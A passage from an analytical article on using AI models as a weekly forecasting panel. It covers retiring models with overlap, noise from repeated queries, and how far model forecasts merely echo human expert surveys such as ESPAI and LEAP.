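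The institute can use the Bank of Japan's remedy, an overlap between old and new members, more easily than the Bank can, because it can keep a departing model running for as long as the developer still offers it. AIRO already reports each model's forecast separately, so readers can follow individual members. A model that starts each week with no memory of its last answer also avoids one source of panel conditioning, though its web searches could turn up AIRO's published forecasts.

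The same model also often gave a different number when Kauk repeated a question. By a rough calculation from his figures, one model's answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about four points. AIRO's models do research first and may be steadier, but a one-point change from one week to the next could easily be noise. Asking each model five or ten times a week would reduce that noise at little cost.

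More runs would not add independent opinions. The middle 90 percent of Kauk's models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for ESPAI's researchers. He thinks the models largely echo what people have written, including expert polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers' training choices probably shape the answers as well. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, so they may share many influences. Their figure for 2050 was three times LEAP's, so they are not simply copying it, but agreement between AIRO and a human survey would still be weaker confirmation than it looks. A human panel and AIRO would be most useful together if both answered the same question in the same week, so the institute could track the gap between them as well as the two medians.
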